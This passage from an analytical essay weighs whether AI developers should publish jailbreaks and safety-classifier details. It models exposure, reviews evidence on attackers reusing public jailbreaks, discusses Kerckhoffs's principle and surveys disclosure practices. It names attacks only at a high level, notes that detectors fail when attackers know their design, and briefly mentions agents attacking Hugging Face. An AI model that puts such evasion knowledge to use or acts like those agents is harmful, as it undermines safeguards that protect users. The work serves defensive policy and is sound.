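The answer changes if one of the two models is open-weight and people keep using its existing copies for 900 days. Without publication, exposure is 300 + 900 = 1,200 units. With publication, it is 30*m* + 900*m* = 930*m*, so publication reduces exposure only if *m* is below about 1.3. If both models are open-weight, publication doesn't shorten the time either is exposed, and it increases harm if it attracts any extra attackers.

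| Situation | Unpublished | Published | Publishing does less harm if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models their developers can fix | 600 | 60*m* | *m* is below 10 |
| The same, but 5% of attempts still work after the published flaw is fixed | 600 | 87*m* | *m* is below 6.9 |
| One fixable model, one open-weight | 1,200 | 930*m* | *m* is below 1.3 |
| Two open-weight models | 1,800 | 1,800*m* | *m* is below 1 |

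The second row shows exposure when the fix is only partial. Over the same 300 days, each model is fully open for 30 days and 5% open for the other 270, which is equivalent to 43.5 days of full exposure.

The comparison so far leaves out telling both developers privately. If they fixed the flaw completely within 60 days of a private warning, exposure would be 120 units, and publishing afterwards would add none. That is better than immediate publication whenever *m* is above 2. Immediate publication makes most sense when private reports have failed, or when attackers already have the technique.

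Secrecy may also fail. Suppose nobody warns the developers, the jailbreak leaks on day 100, and both developers fix it 30 days later. Exposure is 200 units before the leak and 60*m* after it. Publishing on the first day would have caused only 60*m* units of exposure, so it would have been better for any value of *m*. If a leak is likely, the developers need to hear about the flaw soon, but a private warning is still enough.

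These calculations treat all attackers as equally dangerous, though people who learn about a jailbreak from a paper may be less skilled than those who found it themselves. The seriousness of the harm does not change the break-even value of *m*, because it multiplies both sides equally, but a wrong guess does more damage when the harm is serious. If a developer thinks *m* is 5 and it turns out to be 20, the result might be a lot of spam or help with a biological weapon, depending on what the jailbreak allows.

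### Whether attackers use published jailbreaks

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of *m* for any jailbreak. Making one would require counting how many attackers used a technique before it was published and how many used it afterward. Developers could try this with their own logs.

Jailbreaks circulate in public. *Do Anything Now* (2023) identified 131 communities that shared jailbreak prompts, and 28 user accounts that had kept improving them for more than 100 days. The most effective prompts succeeded almost every time on some models. But many people share jailbreaks out of curiosity or to write fiction, so these numbers don't measure how many people used them to do harm.

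Google has published more direct evidence. Its threat analysts had seen a "handful" of cases in which attackers made low-effort attempts to jailbreak Gemini with publicly known prompts, Computer Weekly reported. In one, a skilled hacking group pasted in public prompts and asked for code. Gemini wrote a simple conversion script but refused a follow-up request. So some serious attackers try published jailbreaks, but these attempts achieved little.

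Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) later found that attackers had moved on to using AI-enabled malware in real operations. In February, Google (2026) said it had not seen advanced groups attack frontier models directly. Neither statement settles the question, because attackers can misuse a model without a jailbreak, and Google may not count tricking a model into helping as a direct attack. Google can also report only the misuse it detects.

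Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite later, more worrying reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say where these groups got their techniques. The groups may have taken some from research papers, copied some from internet forums or invented them.

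### Whether publication speeds up repairs

For ordinary software, there is good evidence that publishing vulnerabilities puts pressure on vendors to fix them. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, which used records from CERT/CC and another vulnerability database, reports that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

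That gain is useful but much smaller than the 270 days in the calculation above. If publication shortened the repair of a jailbreak from 300 days to 271, *m* would have to be below about 1.1 for publication to do less harm. The actual time saved for jailbreaks could be higher or lower, but anyone who expects publication to produce a fix ten times faster should have a specific reason, such as that the developer already has a fix and has not installed it.

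*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* studied attacks on software using security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. After immediate disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more of the possible targets, but their total volume was slightly lower. Total volume is close to what the exposure calculation is meant to estimate, so the lower volume gives some support to immediate publication.

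The evidence is less favourable to publishing working attack code before a patch exists. SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn't encourage patching or help defense, data shows* describes a study that found this practice creates a lot of danger and little benefit. Even once a patch exists, it doesn't protect people who haven't installed it. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, in about nine of the 15 months studied, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them. Developers that run their own models avoid the problem of uninstalled patches because their customers have nothing to install.

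Nobody appears to have measured whether publishing jailbreaks gets them fixed sooner. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested known attacks on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 every two weeks and found that nearly all of them became less effective around the time of one update, but the tests could not show whether publication was the reason. Publication does not guarantee a fix, since FAR.AI's successful attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro relied mostly on public techniques.

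A developer could collect better evidence fairly easily. For each jailbreak, it could record when it first learned of the technique, when the technique became public, when a fix went live, and how many accounts tried the technique each week. After 50 cases, the developer could compare published and unpublished jailbreaks. The comparison would be imperfect, because people choose which jailbreaks to publish, but it would be much better than guessing *m*.

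### Kerckhoffs's principle and published defences

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Only the key, which the army can change, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, as "The enemy knows the system being used". Security engineers now apply the principle to systems of all kinds.

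The principle does not require a developer to publish everything. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system's design can make its flaws harder to find. They object to relying on secrecy, because a designer who expects it to protect a system may build the system badly, and outsiders who could have found the mistakes never see the design.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use game theory to show how secrecy can help attackers. In their model, honest and malicious hackers choose which system to examine. Honest hackers report the flaws they find, and malicious ones exploit them. Secrecy makes a system harder to examine, and malicious hackers usually gain more from a flaw than honest ones do.

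Suppose it takes $20,000 worth of work to examine a secret system. An honest researcher who expects a $10,000 bounty will not bother, but a criminal who expects $200,000 in ransom will. If the design were public and examining it cost almost nothing, both would look. Among *n* hackers who examine a system, the probability that hacker *i* finds the flaw first is

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = *w*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>),

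where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the hacker's skill, *w* is a function that rises with skill, and the sum runs over all *n* hackers. If the researcher and the criminal are equally skilled, each has a 50% chance with the open system. The criminal is certain to be first with the secret one.

Park and Park prove a similar result for many hackers and many systems. Secrecy also reduces the number of people examining a system, so a secret system might be safer because nobody examines it at all. They find that this effect disappears quickly as the number of hackers grows. If five hackers examine a system on average, the probability that nobody does is under 1%.

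The model fits jailbreaks only partly, because it assumes that an honest report leads to a repair and does not cover what happens after someone finds a flaw. An honest discovery is worth less if the developer can only partly fix the jailbreak. The proof for many hackers also assumes that at least some honest researchers can examine an open system for free.

However, Park and Park define openness broadly, to include promising not to sue researchers and paying them for reports, as well as publishing how a system works. A developer could therefore get some of the benefit of openness by giving researchers a safe harbour, free test accounts and a decent bounty, while keeping the details of its classifiers secret.

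### Why classifiers are harder to publish than ciphers

A good cipher is practically unbreakable even for someone who knows everything about it except the key, but a classifier has no such key. It always makes some mistakes, and the more an attacker knows about how it decides, the easier it is to find text that it wrongly lets through.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe an early example of how publishing a safeguard can help people evade it. The creators of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, also built a detector for its articles. When they removed every article that the detector caught, it did worse on the rest, unless they trained it on many of them. Someone with a copy of the detector could likewise publish only the articles it missed. MELON, one of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, was also less effective when attackers knew how it worked.

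Hall and colleagues raise a related problem with any system that pursues a numerical target. People who know the target can aim for a good score instead of what the score was supposed to measure. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in ordinary security, where fully describing a system should not make it less useful.

These objections apply more to some details than to others. Publishing a classifier's general design helps competitors build the same thing and gives an attacker only a rough idea of what to expect. The weights and threshold help an attacker far more, and Anthropic keeps its own private.

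Weights and thresholds can therefore serve some of the purpose of a cipher's key, but they do so poorly, since AISI's automated attack succeeded without them. A developer can at least change the classifier often, as an army changes its keys. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months as new techniques appeared.

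They then retrained the detector every week on new requests, using its own judgements as labels. This cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. Self-training worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. To catch completely new techniques, they built a second system that combined each suspicious prompt with known harmful questions and checked whether a model answered them.

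Regular retraining should make publication safer, because details about last month's classifier become less useful. However, the people who wrote the jailbreaks in this test were not trying to beat this detector. A determined attacker might also adapt every week, and could try to mislead a detector that is retrained on its own classifications.

For most defences, a developer can publish the design and the results of tests by attackers who knew that design, and keep the current weights, thresholds and recent training examples private. If a defence fails once attackers know its design, the developer should improve it before relying on it, even when publishing nothing.

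### Choices between silence and full publication

Developers have several options short of publishing everything, and have used most of them.

| Choice | Real use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Microsoft researchers said they told five companies about Crescendo three months before publication | Misses anyone not on the list |
| Embargo | A team led by Google DeepMind published its attack on ChatGPT 90 days after telling OpenAI | Someone else may find the flaw first |
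| The class of attack without the full recipe | Staff of three developers helped write *The Attacker Moves Second*, which shortened some examples | Honest researchers find it harder to check the result |
| Details or code for vetted researchers | Anthropic gave university researchers confidential details of many-shot jailbreaking before publishing | Any recipient may leak them |
| The defence alone | Google DeepMind described its probes for Gemini | Other developers may not learn which attack to test for |
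| A redacted safety report | OpenAI redacted parts of the outside investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face | The developer may remove embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones |

The example of sharing with vetted researchers involved details, not code. There is no clear public case of a developer giving jailbreak code only to vetted outside researchers, although members of the Frontier Model Forum share collections of jailbreaks with one another.

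Developers can combine these choices. If a jailbreak works on both Claude and an open-weight model, Anthropic could tell the open-weight model's developer immediately, then publish the class of attack and a defence 60 days later. It could give the working prompts to a government institute for testing but never publish them, because copies of the open-weight model will stay vulnerable.

How much time a developer gains by withholding the recipe depends on the attack. AISI's attack took an expert weeks to reproduce, but one sentence about how a simple attack works may be enough for anyone to copy it. Before publishing the class of an attack, a developer could give the draft to a few skilled staff who have not seen the recipe and time how long they take to reproduce the attack.

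*ADVERSA* (2026), a paper from outside the large developers, describes jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but leaves out the exact prompts. Its author offers the full materials to researchers on request. The author told none of the three companies before publication, because the general techniques were already well known. Withholding the prompts was sensible, but a short email to each company would have taken little effort, and a developer may not know that a familiar technique still works on its latest model.

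According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI withheld some attacks but published its minimum standard for defences. Companies with weak safeguards can therefore learn what to build without attackers learning as much about what to try.

A redacted safety report is useful only if readers can tell what kind of information is missing. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack noted the important redactions, and California requires developers to include similar notes in their published safety documents when it is safe to do so. A good note might read, "We removed two paragraphs that explain how to reproduce a jailbreak that still works."

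### Commercial motives

A company may call a flaw too dangerous to publish when it is mainly embarrassing. Publication can put off customers, help competitors copy a defence, and give lawyers evidence that the company knew about a risk. Park and Park note that software vendors have long cited security to justify secrecy that also protected their business interests, and that AI companies have begun to use similar arguments.

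Developers take legal liability seriously. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from frontier AI. OpenAI retreated from that position after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start.

Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason to withhold some details of a defence, since a company that spent a year building a classifier may not want to give it to competitors. Hall and colleagues respond that software companies made the same argument for decades, yet greater openness does not appear to have severely damaged their industry. The case for secrecy is also weaker for defences than for products, because the public benefits when a rival's model becomes safer.

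Publicity gives developers a reason to publish. A paper about a strong defence advertises the model it protects, and a paper about an attack can make rivals look careless. Withholding can also attract attention, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers how capable it is. OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 brought the company a lot of publicity, though that may have played no part in the decision.

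Individual researchers have similar incentives. An attack on a famous model can make someone's reputation, and showing that a defence fails once is usually easier than showing that it works in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that when a company treats researchers badly, some publish in retaliation or to force a quick repair. They cite an independent researcher who publicly disclosed six vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products. A developer that answers reports promptly and keeps its promises gives researchers less reason to do this.

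A decision to publish or withhold can be right even if the motive is commercial. Outsiders can rarely prove what the motive was, but they can check whether a developer is consistent. If it publishes jailbreaks that work on rivals' models but withholds equally serious ones that work only on its own, safety is probably not its main reason. A developer can guard against this bias by writing its rules for publication in advance and having staff apply them before they know whose model is affected.
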